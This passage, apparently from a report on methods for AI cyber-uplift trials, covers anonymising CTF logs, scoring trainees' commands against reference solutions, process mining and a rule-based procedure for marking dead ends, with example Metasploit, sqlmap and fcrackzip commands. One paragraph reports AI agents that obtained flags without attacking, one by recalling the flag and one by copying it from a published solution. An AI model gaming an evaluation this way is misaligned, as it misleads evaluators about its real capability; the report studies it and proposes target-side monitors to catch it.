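The judgment helps a university that sends its logs to one distant research group more than one that posts them on the web. The Court added that data passed to others counts as personal if one can't rule out that they have reasonable means of identifying someone. People who download a public file may include the trainees' classmates, who might be able to identify them.

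*Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) proposes three checks for whether data is anonymous. It is a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The checks are whether anyone could isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person, or infer something specific and meaningful about them. Data that passes all three is safely anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs closer analysis. The board treats everything known to relate to one person as a single record. A trace of 77 timed commands is almost certainly unique, so a command log fails the first check.

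The closer analysis doesn't help much when the log is public. The EDPB lists friends and colleagues among the people who might identify someone, and it warns against assuming that nobody would want to try. It also expects AI agents to make re-identification easier. If even one person is identifiable, the whole dataset counts as containing personal data unless that person's part is handled separately.

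By this standard, "anonymous" is too strong a word for a public log that covers small classes and gives exact times. But the draft appeared five years after the first release. The EDPB also does not expect anyone who properly applied the 2014 guidance from its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, to repeat the assessment.

The law may also change, because the European Commission has proposed adding some of the Court's wording to the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) presents the planned amendments as clarifications that keep the same level of protection. Stalla-Bourdillon, in *Deja vu in data protection*, objects that the Commission took some of the Court's sentences and left out equally important ones.

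### What an AI trial adds

A person can read 13,446 short commands in a day or two, but an AI trial produces far more text, and much of it is more private than commands.

In a small trial, a participant's messages to an AI assistant could identify them, for example if they wrote, "I've been an accountant for ten years and I don't understand ports." Researchers can publish a category for each message, such as "asks for a command" or "asks for an explanation", instead of the text. Other researchers then can't check the categories or see whether the AI named a Metasploit module before the participant typed it. The original team can preserve some of this information by adding a yes-or-no field for each command that shows whether it appeared in an earlier AI reply.

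Participants may paste a real password or access key into a prompt along with an error message. A filter can replace each credential with its own consistent label, so that reuse remains visible. In a CTF, however, the task is often to find passwords and secret strings, so a filter that removes everything resembling a password will also remove flags and cracked passphrases. To prevent this, the researchers need to give the filter a list of the exercise's own secrets to keep.

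**Clipboard contents.** A recorder that saves everything a participant copies may capture private messages or passwords from other programs. A safer approach is to record only what the participant pastes into the sandbox and publish a similarity score between that text and the AI's last few replies. The score shows roughly how much the participant copied from the AI, but not what they changed. Correcting one digit of an address barely affects the score, even though that correction may have made the attack work.

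Typing rhythm can act as a biometric, a trait that identifies a person. Nnamoko and colleagues collected behavioural data for this purpose from people entering fictitious details, and describe the published data as anonymised. Removing names, however, leaves the typing pattern that identifies the person. It is uncertain how well typing rhythm would identify people in shell sessions, which contain many short commands and pasted lines. Beltz and colleagues released the keylogs of skilled attackers through a research data repository. A more cautious team could publish only one time per finished command, but analysts would then lose the pauses within a line, which might show where a participant was unsure.

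If participants use a commercial model, the company that runs it may keep their conversations after the researchers have deleted their copies. After the Court's judgment, researchers in the EU should name the company as a recipient before they collect anything. They can also sign a contract that forbids the company to keep the data, but the EDPB regards contracts as a supplement to technical measures, since the parties may change or ignore a contract. Running an open model on the university's computers avoids the problem, but the trial then measures the uplift from that model, which may not be the one people are worried about.

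A complete transcript of a working attack could help someone repeat it outside the sandbox. Researchers can build the exercise from old vulnerabilities that most organisations have already fixed, though the results may not apply to new ones. Alternatively, they can publish only the failed attempts and show the rest to vetted researchers, but this distorts the public data. If each arm has 100 people, and 10 succeed without AI and 30 with it, the public file will contain 90 people from the control arm and 70 from the AI arm. Comparing the two groups' milestones would make the AI look less useful than it was, because the file leaves out the people it helped to succeed. Publishing the times of everyone's milestones, without the commands, would correct this at little risk.

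### How being recorded might change behaviour

People who know they are being recorded may hesitate to type a silly guess, or may read the manual first to look competent. Švábenský and colleagues designed their logger not to disturb the exercise, but the trainees had consented to the recording, so they knew about it. The group ran no unrecorded sessions for comparison, so its data can't show whether the logging changed what people did. The researchers mention hiding the logger as a future challenge, mainly to prevent tampering. Hiding it wouldn't solve this problem, since trainees who had given informed consent would still know they were being recorded.

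Recording does little harm to a trial if it affects both arms equally. Suppose that without recording, 20% of the control arm and 35% of the AI arm would capture a flag, an uplift of 15 percentage points. If recording lowers both figures by 5 points, the uplift is still 15 points. But the AI arm has its conversations recorded as well as its commands. If that makes people embarrassed to ask basic questions, the AI arm might drop by 10 points while the control arm drops by 5, and the measured uplift would be only 10 points.

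The bias could also go the other way. Participants in the AI arm may guess that the researchers want to see them use the AI, and so use it more than they would at home. In the control arm, recording may discourage people from secretly opening a chatbot, or it may lead them to use one on their phones instead. We lack evidence on how large these effects are in a CTF trial.

Researchers could measure how recording affects uplift by randomly assigning both AI access and the recording of conversations and web searches, which gives four groups. They would compare the number of flags captured, since that data is available for every participant, recorded or not. Participants would have to agree beforehand to be assigned to either level of recording. The drawback is that detecting a difference in uplift between recorded and unrecorded participants takes about four times as many people as detecting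 an uplift of the same size.

An easier option is to record both arms as similarly as possible, for example by saving the control arm's web searches as fully as the AI arm's conversations. Participants in both arms then have about the same reason to feel watched, but the researchers must also protect the control arm's search histories.

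## Comparing commands with a model solution on two teaching platforms

The designer of an exercise usually knows at least one route to the flag. A program can compare each trainee's commands with that route to measure how far the trainee got, so people who never capture the flag can still receive partial credit. This scoring would suit trials like the one by Aguirre and colleagues, in which almost nobody finished the harder attacks.

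Švábenský and colleagues compared two versions of this idea on real logs from two groups. The 20 people at the 2020 summer school entered 2,382 commands on KYPO, and 26 students entered 3,178 on EDURange. Both groups averaged about 120 commands per person, more than a teacher with a full class could read during a lesson.

### KYPO's graph of expected steps

A teacher on KYPO writes out the solution once, in a structured text file. The platform turns this file into a reference graph, in which each node is a state, such as "Metasploit opened", and each arrow is a command leading from one state to the next. Some states are mandatory and others, such as having read a tool's help page, are optional. The teacher can also add branches where any one of several paths is acceptable. Andreolini, Colacino and colleagues had already modelled trainees' activity as directed graphs and scored its speed and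 precision in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Trainee Performance in Cyber Range Exercises* (2020).

*Automated Feedback for Participants of Hands-on Cybersecurity Training* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2023) includes a small reference graph for one Metasploit attack. After selecting an attack module, the trainee can set the attacker's address (`LHOST`), the target's address (`RHOST`) and the target's port (`RPORT`) in any order, then launch the attack with either `exploit` or `run`. The shortest solution takes six commands.

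After the exercise, the platform goes through a trainee's commands in order and tries to match each one to an arrow. It uses regular expressions, which are text patterns that can allow for variations in how people type a command. The platform labels a matching command "correct", or "possible" if an earlier step may be missing. It labels a command that matches nothing "unknown". The log below is invented, but its labels follow from the published graph and rules.

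| Command | Label | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `msfconsole` | correct | opens Metasploit |
| `use exploit/linux/backdoor` | correct | selects the module |
| `set LHOST 172.1.18.7` | unknown | gives the target's address instead of the attacker's |
| `set RHOST 172.1.18.7` | correct | gives the target's address |
| `set RPORT 4200` | correct | gives the port |
| `exploit` | possible | `LHOST` is still wrong |
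| `set LHOST 10.2.154.7` | correct | gives the attacker's address |
| `exploit` | correct | launches the attack with every setting in place |

The trainee confused the two addresses, launched the attack too early and then fixed the mistake. Because KYPO does not record output, the last `exploit` would get the label "correct" even if the attack had failed.

### EDURange's milestones

EDURange records output as well as input, so it can check what a command achieved. Its method was developed from the system that Mirkovic and colleagues built for DETERLab. In that system, a teacher describes each milestone by its machine, input and output, each of which can be a pattern or a wildcard that accepts anything. One sample milestone accepts any machine but requires a command that begins with `find` or `locate` and output that contains `/var/log/136intro-3.jpg`.

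The DETERLab program compares every line of a student's log with every milestone. If all three parts match, it tags the line as a success. If at least some of the input matches but the line isn't a success, it tags the line as a failed attempt. It tags everything else as unrelated. Here is a short invented log for the sample milestone:

| Command | Output | Tag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `locate intro` | three other image files | failed attempt |
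| `cd /var` | none | unrelated |
| `find . -name "*intro*"` | none of the right files | failed attempt |
| `find / -iname "*intro*"` | all five image files | success |

EDURange matches commands in more detail than KYPO by splitting each one into the tool, its options and its arguments, and comparing these parts separately with known solutions. In the last line above, the tool is `find`, the option is `-iname`, and the arguments are the starting folder and the text to look for. With these parts, a program can distinguish a student who chose the right tool with the wrong option from one who chose the wrong tool. If the KYPO reference solution contained only the last line, KYPO's graph would label the other three lines "unknown", without distinguishing a nearly correct command from a change of folder.

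The patterns also show which steps are hard. On DETERLab, students struggled most with milestones that required them to find a command's options and arguments themselves. Some students ran the right command on the wrong machine, which the program could detect because the milestone named the machine.

Across the four DETERLab exercises, the program tagged 35,133 lines (77%) as unrelated, 7,438 as failed attempts and 3,233 as successes. Ignoring many of the unrelated lines, such as `cd`, is probably harmless. But the program would also tag `du -a / | grep -i intro` as unrelated, because it begins with `du`. This command lists every file on the machine with its size and keeps the lines that contain "intro", so it prints the path that the milestone requires.

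Most of the 22 instructors who judged the KYPO and EDURange graphs could interpret them. Švábenský and colleagues acknowledge that their programs can mark a correct but unexpected solution as an error. This matters more in a trial than in a classroom, where the teacher can ask the student about the solution.

### Predicting who will struggle

The same logs can be used to predict who is likely to fail, without comparing every command to a solution, so that a teacher can help during the lesson. In *Detecting Unsuccessful Students in Cybersecurity Exercises in Two Different Learning Environments*, Švábenský, Tkáčik and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 244 people on KYPO and 69 on EDURange. They defined success as completing at least half of an exercise. On KYPO, this meant submitting every correct answer while opening the worked solution for no more than half of the tasks. 63 people on KYPO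 and 14 on EDURange were unsuccessful.

For each KYPO trainee, the researchers calculated 25 features (numbers that summarise a trace), including commands per task, the longest run of repeated commands, wrong answers, solutions opened and time per task. EDURange has no equivalent record of web events, so its 15 features came from the commands, their timing and the errors in their output.

The researchers tried eight classifiers, which are programs that learn from examples to sort people into groups. They divided the students on each platform into ten parts with similar shares of unsuccessful students, trained on nine parts and tested on the tenth, then repeated this until they had tested on every part. They chose the features and settings using a further five-way split within each set of nine, so no model was tested on a student whose data had influenced those choices.

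The table gives results for four of the eight classifiers. A decision tree classifies students through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and a random forest combines many such trees. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and nearest neighbours predicts a student's outcome from those of the most similar students. Sensitivity is the share of unsuccessful students that a classifier identifies correctly, specificity is the corresponding share of successful students, and balanced accuracy is the average of the two.

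| Classifier | KYPO sensitivity | KYPO specificity | KYPO balanced accuracy | EDURange sensitivity | EDURange specificity | EDURange balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 87% | 90% | 88% | 90% | 74% | 82% |
| Random forest | 76% | 96% | 86% | 70% | 87% | 79% |
| Logistic regression | 78% | 89% | 83% | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71% | 96% | 84% | 5% | 87% | 46% |

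Ordinary accuracy would be misleading, because a program that called every EDURange student successful would be correct for 80% of them without finding anyone who needed help. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%. The paper reports that all eight classifiers did much better than this kind of baseline, but nearest neighbours did worse on EDURange, where it found only one of the 14 unsuccessful students.

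The KYPO figures are less impressive than they look because one feature, the number of solutions opened per task, partly defines the outcome. Anyone who opened more than half of the solutions was counted as unsuccessful, so a decision tree can identify these people with a single split. The EDURange features don't have this problem, but the 14 unsuccessful students were divided among ten test sets. Each set contained only one or two of them, so a single student could change the average sensitivity by five or ten percentage points.

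Birdwell, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *From Logs to Learning*, give a reason to distrust the ranking of classifiers. They used nearly the same procedure and the same 50% threshold on 67 EDURange students, but logistic regression did best, with a balanced accuracy of 92.5%, and the decision tree did worst, with 60%. They suggest that a different method of choosing features might have favoured other classifiers. A researcher who picked the decision tree because it did best on both platforms in the larger study could therefore easily have picked the wrong one. Small samples affect the DETERLab work too, since the 80% accuracy that Vinlove and colleagues reported comes from 20 test cases, four of which were false alarms.

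Commands per minute and the average number of commands per task were useful features on both platforms. This transfer is modest because the researchers trained separate models for each platform and did not test a KYPO model on EDURange students or the reverse.

They also tested the models on half of each log, to imitate a lesson in progress. Balanced accuracy fell by less than 10 points on KYPO and by up to 13 on EDURange. During a real lesson, though, nobody can tell when a log is half complete, because its final length isn't known yet.

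The features that carried over are hard to interpret in an AI uplift trial. Someone who asks an AI for a command, waits and pastes the answer will enter few commands per minute, as participant B did in the constructed example. A model trained on unaided students could misclassify that person as struggling or as skilled. To predict what would have happened to participants who ran out of time, researchers would need to train and check the model separately in each arm.

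### Feedback for 58 trainees

KYPO's developers used the comparison to give trainees feedback as soon as they finished. In the 2023 study, 58 students at Masaryk University and The Hague University of Applied Sciences completed an exercise using Nmap, Metasploit and John the Ripper. The average student entered 71 commands and took less than two hours. The platform then showed each student the reference graph, their own graph, a timeline of their commands and an analysis of their errors.

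The student's own graph is a conformance analysis, which compares the steps the student took with the expected ones. The error analysis checks individual commands, first for five types of syntax error: an unknown command, an incorrect argument, an incorrect option, a missing mandatory parameter and an incorrect parameter. If the syntax is right, the program checks for an unknown or incorrect network address. The mistaken `LHOST` line in the table above is correct Metasploit syntax, so only this second check could catch it.

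Of the 58 students, 45 completed a survey. On a five-point scale, they rated the reference graph easiest to understand (4.49), followed by the timeline (4.31), their own graph (3.98) and the error analysis (3.53). They found the timeline clear but not very useful. Some students noticed that the platform had labelled steps "unknown" even though they had helped solve the task, and others found that the error analysis flagged correct commands or missed wrong ones. Someone has to update the solution and error files by hand to fix these mistakes.

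The survey measured opinions but did not test what students learned. Švábenský and colleagues propose a randomised comparison of students with and without the feedback, followed by a knowledge test.

Error counts could mislead as an outcome for an AI trial, although they are automatic and available for every participant. An AI assistant that writes commands will probably get the syntax right most of the time, so the count could fall in the AI arm even if nobody got closer to the flag. For example, a participant may paste ten syntactically correct commands that attack the wrong service. Researchers would also have to wait until the last task is over to show participants their feedback, because the reference graph gives away the solution.

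### Valid routes that the designer did not foresee

Suppose the Metasploit exercise is part of a trial, and an AI assistant writes a short Python program that exploits the same weakness. The participant enters `python3 attack.py` and gets into the target. The participant has visited none of the states in the reference graph for this attack, so they appear to have made no progress.

This error does little harm if it is equally common in both arms. Suppose each arm has 100 people, and 50 in the control arm and 60 in the AI arm break in, an uplift of 10 percentage points. If one in ten of the successful people in each arm took an unforeseen route, a program would count 45 and 54, and the measured uplift would be 9 points. But if four in ten of the successful people in the AI arm took such a route, the program would count 45 and 36, and the AI would seem to have lowered the success rate by 9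 points.

We don't know how much AI assistance changes the routes people take, but some evidence comes from AI agents working alone. *FACET* (2026) analysed 39,136 commands from successful runs on a range of terminal tasks and found that `cat`, `python3` and `ls` made up 69.5% of them. Command names alone show little about what an agent did, since `cat` can display a file or create one, and `python3` can do almost anything. A pattern that matches `nmap` would miss a port scan that an agent had written in Python. People who copy from an assistant may also run scripts like this instead of the usual tools.

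The bias could instead exaggerate the uplift. AI models are trained on many published solutions, so an assistant may steer people towards the standard solution while people without AI improvise. The program would then miss more of the control arm's progress.

Scoring the similarity between a participant's graph and the reference graph makes matters worse. Artioli, Andreolini and colleagues, in *Evaluating Trainees in Large Cyber Exercises*, examine a score that does this. If V<sub>u</sub> is the set of states in the trainee's graph and V<sub>r</sub> the set in the reference graph, the first half of the score is

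|V<sub>u</sub> ∩ V<sub>r</sub>| / |V<sub>u</sub> ∪ V<sub>r</sub>|,

the number of states in both graphs divided by the number in either. The second half applies the same formula to the arrows, and the score is the average of the two.

If the reference graph has 100 states because it covers many alternative paths, a participant who reaches the goal through four states gets 0.04 for states, while one who wanders through eight and never reaches the goal gets 0.08. The same thing happened in a simulated exercise with 50 machines, where an expert who took the shortest route scored 0.035 and a beginner who failed scored 0.07. Adding more routes to the reference graph can therefore lower the scores of the people who do best.

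Artioli and colleagues split the exercise into a small graph for each machine and a global graph that connects them. The expert then scored 0.95 on individual machines and the beginner between 0.10 and 0.20. On the global graph, the similarity score still ranked the beginner higher. A different score divides the length of the shortest reference route by the length of the trainee's shortest route. It correctly gave the expert 1 and the beginner 0, but it gives no credit to anyone who doesn't finish. The problem grows with the size of an exercise, and some current exercises are long. For example, UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a 32-step attack on a corporate network.

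For a trial, it is therefore better to count the milestones each participant reached, or record how long they took to reach them, than to measure how closely their commands resemble a model solution.

### Making the comparison fair

The most reliable remedy is to define milestones by the state of the machines rather than by commands. For the Metasploit attack, the milestone could be that the vulnerable service on the target has started a shell. A small monitoring program on the target can record when this happens, no matter whether the participant used Metasploit, a Python program or a method nobody had thought of.

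State-based milestones also expose people who obtain a flag without attacking anything. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag* (2026) describes two AI agents that did so. One called its challenge "well-known" and produced the flag from its own reasoning. The other couldn't reach the target, so it copied the flag from the organisers' published solution, which it found online. A scorer who looked only at the flags would count both as successful attacks, but a monitor on the target would have recorded no break-in.

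However, some progress, such as learning which port is vulnerable, doesn't change any machine. The researchers can ask participants to submit the port number, as KYPO does with the answers to its tasks, but the question is also a hint about what to look for. The hint may help the control arm more than the AI arm, because the assistant might have suggested looking for the port anyway. The trial would then underestimate the uplift.

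Researchers who have to rely on commands can prepare several reference routes. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells* (2026) warns that milestones taken from a published solution may cover only one of several workable routes, and recommends a separate sequence of checkpoints for each. A participant's score could then be the furthest point reached on any route, so people aren't penalised for ignoring the others. The checkpoints would need comparable values across routes, though, because completing three steps of a four-step route is not equivalent to completing three steps of a ten-step one.

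Birdwell and colleagues found that listing all the solutions can be a bottleneck in designing an exercise. They suggest that language models could generate solutions for experts to check. This has a further advantage in an AI trial, because the models are likely to generate some of the routes they will later give participants. The researchers should also run a pilot with unaided people, or the list will favour the AI arm.

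New routes will still turn up in the real data. Researchers can reasonably add them if they then rescore everybody in both arms. They also need to search the traces of people who didn't capture the flag, because someone who took an equally good route but ran out of time deserves the same partial credit. Unmatched commands are harder to notice in those traces, because there is no correct flag to contradict the missing milestones.

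People can review the unmatched commands if they don't know which arm each trace came from. Otherwise, a scorer who expects the AI to help may look harder for progress in the AI arm. A trial with 150 people and 120 commands each would produce 18,000 commands, and if 77% matched nothing, as on DETERLab, about 13,900 would need review. At ten seconds per command, this would take one scorer less than 40 hours, which is manageable. Using two scorers would double the hours but show how often they disagree.

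Removing the AI conversations and participant numbers may not hide the arm, because a long pasted command with neat explanatory comments looks like an AI assistant wrote it. The researchers can reformat commands and delete comments before scoring, and ask each scorer to guess the arm of every trace. If the guesses are right much more often than chance, the scorers weren't blind, and the researchers should check whether the scorers' disputed decisions favoured one arm.

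## Finding strategies and dead ends without a model solution

Without a reference solution, an analyst can look for regularities in what trainees did. Researchers at Masaryk University have tried two approaches. One is process mining, which produces a graph of the order in which events tend to happen. The other uses pattern mining to find commands that occur together and clustering to group trainees who behave alike. Both approaches can reveal routes that the designer didn't foresee. Neither identifies dead ends directly, but an analyst can find them with a few explicit rules.

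### How process mining turns a log into a graph

Process mining methods, developed for business software, reconstruct a process from a log of events. Each event needs a case (the run of the process it belongs to), an activity (the step it represents) and a timestamp or some other sign of its order. Macak and colleagues use the trainee as the case, so each case is one person's trace. In one of their examples, user 1 entered `nmap -sL 10.1.26.9:5050` at 10:32:16. The case is user 1, the activity is `nmap`, and the rest of the line is a parameter that the graph can leave out.

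The analyst has to decide how much of each line to include in the activity. If the activity contains only the command's name, the graph stays small, but `ssh root@172.18.1.5` and `ssh admin@172.18.1.5` become the same activity, so a trainee who tries two accounts seems to repeat one command. If it contains the whole line, nearly every line gets its own node.

Macak and colleagues found that a type of graph called a heuristic net suited teachers best. To build one, a program first counts how often each activity comes directly after each other activity, across all traces. Write |a>b| for the number of times b comes directly after a. The program then calculates a dependency measure for each pair, which comes from Weijters, van der Aalst and Alves de Medeiros, in *Process Mining with the HeuristicsMiner Algorithm*:

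(|a>b| − |b>a|) / (|a>b| + |b>a| + 1)

If `set` comes directly after `use` 9 times and `use` comes directly after `set` once, the measure is (9 − 1) / (9 + 1 + 1) = 8/11, or about 0.73. A value near 1 means `use` nearly always comes before `set`, and 0 means the two orders are equally common. The extra 1 in the denominator keeps the value low when there are few cases, so one case against none gives only 0.5, while 50 against none gives 0.98.

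Finally, the program draws an arrow wherever the measure is above a chosen threshold. In pm4py, the software library that Macak and colleagues used, the analyst can also remove rare activities from the graph by setting a minimum number of occurrences.

Researchers who draw one graph for each arm of a trial should use equal numbers of traces, because the measure can be higher for a larger group even when everyone behaves in the same way. If b follows a for all three people in a small group, the measure is 3/4, and if it does so for all 30 people in a larger group, it is 30/31. With a threshold of 0.8, only the larger group's graph would have an arrow.

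Trial and error is also easily lost from the graph. A trainee who alternates between `set` and `exploit` ten times produces ten steps in one direction and nine in the other, so the measure is 1/20 and the graph has no arrow between them. Weijters and colleagues handle such loops with a second formula. They count how often a trace goes from one activity to the other and straight back, then divide that count by the count plus 1. This trainee's trace contains 18 such returns, which gives 18/19, or 0.95.

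### What the graphs of real sessions showed

Macak and colleagues examined 15 sessions of six games. The sessions had 4 to 20 trainees, lasted about two hours on average, and produced 370 to 3,000 events each, or about 108 per trainee. Software can process that many events almost instantly, but the resulting graphs had tens or hundreds of nodes and were too complicated to read. The researchers therefore suggest starting with only platform events, picking out a task that looks unusual, and then adding the commands for that task.

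For the task on which every trainee took two hints, the graph of platform events contained an unexpected loop, caused by a bug in KYPO. When the two trainees who had given up submitted the correct flag from the solution, the platform sent them back to the solution page instead of on to the next task. In a trial, the time lost to such a bug could look like a dead end, and it would mostly affect whichever arm opened more solutions.

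Three problems with the data can distort the graphs. One is noise, which in process mining means behaviour that isn't typical of the process, such as stopping early. Many trainees stopped before the end because they ran out of time or lost interest. Unfinished attempts are easy to identify in a CTF because the correct flags mark where each task ends. Removing them would make the graph cleaner, but in a trial, giving up is a result. If AI assistance keeps people going, removing the people who quit would hide that benefit.

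Missing data is harder to notice. Failures in the network or the virtual machines can lose events, and Macak and colleagues found that the resulting graphs usually look normal. For example, if the log has lost the middle step of `search`, `use`, `set` for several trainees, the graph shows a direct step from `search` to `set` that nobody took. Analysts have to check for gaps before they draw the graph.

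Unsynchronised clocks can erase an arrow. Suppose nine trainees enter `ssh` and then `ls`, and one enters them in the opposite order. The measure is again 8/11. If clock errors reverse the order for four of the nine, each order has a count of five, and the measure falls to zero.

### Commands that go together and trainees who behave alike

*Student Assessment in Cybersecurity Training Automated by Pattern Mining and Clustering* covers 8,834 commands from 113 trainees. The 72 trainees in Training A used Nmap, Metasploit, John the Ripper and `ssh`. The other 41, in Training B, used Nmap, `ssh` and fcrackzip, a program that guesses the passwords of ZIP archives. Everyone could take hints and search the web.

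Pattern mining looks for combinations that occur often. An association rule has the form "if X, then Y". Its support is the share of all records that contain both X and Y, and its confidence is the share of records with X that also contain Y. Here each record is one command with its arguments, the application (Bash or Metasploit) and the length of the gap before the next command. In Training A, about 36 of every 100 commands were in Metasploit, and 23 of those 36 were followed by a short gap. The rule "if Metasploit, then a short gap" has a support of 23% and a confidence of 23/36, or 64%.

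The study suggests that this rule may reflect a rapid series of simple commands, or trial and error. However, its figures for medium and long gaps imply that about 65% of all commands in Training A had short gaps, so trainees were no quicker in Metasploit than elsewhere. Analysts can check whether a rule only reflects how common Y is by calculating the lift, which is the confidence divided by the overall share of Y. A lift of about 1, as here, means knowing X doesn't help predict Y.

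A sequential pattern is a series of items that occur in a given order, possibly with other items in between. Its support is the share of trainees whose traces contain it. In Training B, most trainees connected with `ssh` only on their second or third try, and about a third used `ls` excessively, up to 17 times in one sequence. In Training A, 71% of trainees entered seven Bash commands, then eight Metasploit commands, then five more Bash commands. The study takes this as confirmation that trainees seldom switched between the two. But a trainee who switched after every command would also match the pattern after enough commands, because other items may come in between. Counting the switches between Bash and Metasploit would be a better test.

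Clustering sorts trainees into groups with similar traces. The study used OPTICS, an algorithm that finds dense groups and treats everyone else as outliers. It described the trainees in two ways. The first was how often they used each tool. The second was a set of five features: the number of Bash commands, the number of Metasploit commands, the average gap, how often the trainee reran a tool with different options, and how often they opened a help page.

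Clustering the participants in Training A by tool counts gave clusters of 31, 14 and 5 people, and 22 outliers. The 14 people in the middle cluster configured the Metasploit attack in few tries but used `ls` and `cd` far more than the others, probably because they couldn't find the files they needed. Clustering by the five features gave clusters of 6, 9, 14 and 6 people. The people in one of the clusters of six entered the most Metasploit commands, with the shortest gaps between commands, and never opened a help page, which suggests trial and error. Those in the largest of these clusters entered the fewest Bash commands, with the longest gaps, and may not have got far.

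Among the outliers, one trainee solved the scanning task with two programs that the designers hadn't expected, while another tried one combination of options after another in John the Ripper. An analyst who discarded outliers would lose data on both the inventive trainees and some of those who most needed help.

These interpretations come from the researchers, and no independent instructors judged the clusters. The trial-and-error cluster differed significantly from the others in its number of Metasploit commands and its average gap, but the algorithm had used those features to form the clusters, so a significant difference was almost guaranteed. The two sets of clusters also hardly overlapped, so a trainee's group depended mostly on which features the researchers had chosen.

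The paper also acknowledges that short and long gaps each have several possible explanations, as in the group's analysis of 50 trainees. For a trial, researchers could cluster all participants together without using the arm labels, then compare how many from each arm fall into each cluster. They would still need to read some traces, because AI users might form their own cluster just by pasting long commands, whatever their strategy.

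### A procedure for marking dead ends

To find dead ends, an analyst needs to divide each trace into episodes, or stretches of work on one thing. Abbott and McClain, at Sandia National Laboratories, described software that divided exercise logs into blocks of task-oriented activity. The procedure below uses simple rules, so two analysts with the same log should get nearly the same answer. It requires a list of milestones but not a route to them.

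1. Label each command with its tool and its target, which is the machine, service or file that the participant is working on. Treat help pages and commands like `ls` and `cd` as part of the episode around them.
2. Start a new episode when the tool or target changes, or when the participant has typed nothing for longer than a chosen limit, the idle-gap threshold. An episode lasts until the next one starts, except that a pause above the threshold counts as idle time and belongs to no episode.
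3. Mark the time of each milestone.
4. Work backwards from the last milestone. Link an episode to a milestone if the participant reached the milestone during it, or if a later linked episode used something that it produced, such as an address, a file or a password.
5. Mark the episodes without a link as possible dead ends.

The fourth step is much easier if the log includes output. Without it, the analyst can only look for values that reappear in later commands.

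In this invented example, a participant has to read a flag on the machine 10.0.0.5. The machine's website hosts a locked archive, `backup.zip`, that contains a password for logging in.

| Minute | Command | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | `nmap 10.0.0.5` | finds file-transfer (FTP), login and web services (milestone) |
| 3 | `ftp 10.0.0.5` | refuses entry without a password |
| 5 | `sqlmap -u http://10.0.0.5/login` | finds no database flaw in the login page |
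| 9 | `sqlmap -u http://10.0.0.5/login --level 3` | tests more thoroughly and finds nothing |
| 21 | `wget http://10.0.0.5/backup.zip` | downloads the archive (milestone) |
| 22 | `fcrackzip -b -u backup.zip` | finds no password |
| 24 | `fcrackzip -b -c a -u backup.zip` | finds no password |
| 27 | `fcrackzip -b -c 1 -u backup.zip` | finds no password |
| 34 | `fcrackzip -D -p words.txt -u backup.zip` | finds the archive's password (milestone) |
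| 36 | `unzip backup.zip` | reveals Anna's login password |
| 37 | `ssh anna@10.0.0.5` | logs in (milestone) |
| 38 | `cat flag.txt` | prints the flag |
| 40 | submits the flag | correct |

The two longest pauses are 12 minutes (from minute 9) and 7 minutes (from minute 27). The result depends on how the threshold treats them:

| Idle-gap threshold | Episodes without a link | Time in them | Idle time |
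| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | `ftp`, `sqlmap`, first three `fcrackzip` runs | 11 min | 19 min |
| 10 minutes | `ftp`, `sqlmap` | 6 min | 12 min |
| 15 minutes | `ftp`, `sqlmap` | 18 min | 0 min |

With a 5-minute threshold, the 7-minute pause splits the password guessing in two. The first part counts as a dead end because it produced nothing the participant used later. With a 10-minute threshold, all four `fcrackzip` runs form one episode that ends in success. With a 15-minute threshold, that episode also includes the long pause after the second `sqlmap` command, so the total triples. The log can't show which total is right because it doesn't record when commands ended.

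The same thing happens with real data. One trainee in *Student Assessment* ran fcrackzip 24 times in about five minutes, often repeating combinations that had already failed. The trainee then paused for 4 minutes and 20 seconds, probably to look for help, and entered a correct command. The failed runs would count as a dead end under a four-minute threshold but as part of a success under a five-minute one. The study used a 20-minute inactivity cut-off, which it calls arbitrary.

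How the analyst defines an approach matters as much as the threshold. In the invented log, the option `-b` makes fcrackzip try every combination of characters, while `-D` makes it try a list of words. If the analyst treats these as two approaches, the 12 minutes from minute 22 to minute 34 count as a dead end even with a threshold of 15 minutes.

**Useful elimination.** The `ftp` episode left no file or password that would link it to a milestone, but it contributed to the later milestones by narrowing the search. The scan had just shown that the service was open, and one command ruled out the easiest way in. A workable rule is to count an episode as elimination if the participant tested something plausible at the time, got a clear negative result in one attempt, and then moved on. By this rule, the time in dead ends falls to 9, 4 or 16 minutes, depending on the threshold.

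The `sqlmap` episode is less clear. Testing the login page was sensible, and because a quick test with no result doesn't prove that the page is safe, a more thorough second test was defensible. A person has to judge such cases by what the participant knew at the time, not by the solution. The judgement is simpler when the organisers have planted false trails, because they know which ones lead nowhere.

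Recording AI conversations can change a trial's result even when participants behave the same way. Suppose this participant sent messages to an assistant at minutes 29 and 32, and the analyst adds them to the trace. The messages split the 7-minute pause into gaps shorter than a 5-minute threshold, so the `fcrackzip` runs become one successful episode and the dead-end time falls from 9 minutes to 4. If a participant in the control arm searched the web during the same pause and the search wasn't recorded, the total would stay at 9. Researchers should therefore calculate dead ends from the commands alone when they compare the arms. They should also choose the threshold before they see the data and report results for a shorter and a longer one.

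### Labelling episodes with language models

Applying such rules by hand is slow. In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2026) studied students analysing data in programming notebooks with an AI assistant. Labelling one student's log took more than two hours on average, even with a screen recording to help. They used Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, to divide 7,315 events from 28 students into episodes, each with a single goal, and then into steps such as writing code and checking the output. The model also labelled each step by whether the student had run into difficulty and whether the step had succeeded.

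One of the researchers checked a tenth of the labels and found 75% of those correct. The model was right 81% of the time about whether a step had succeeded and 71% of the time about how the student had used AI. This is the closest test so far of what a dead-end study would need, although the task was data analysis rather than an attack. The percentages also measure only the accuracy of the labels, not of the points where episodes begin and end. In the invented log, one misplaced boundary was enough to create a dead end.

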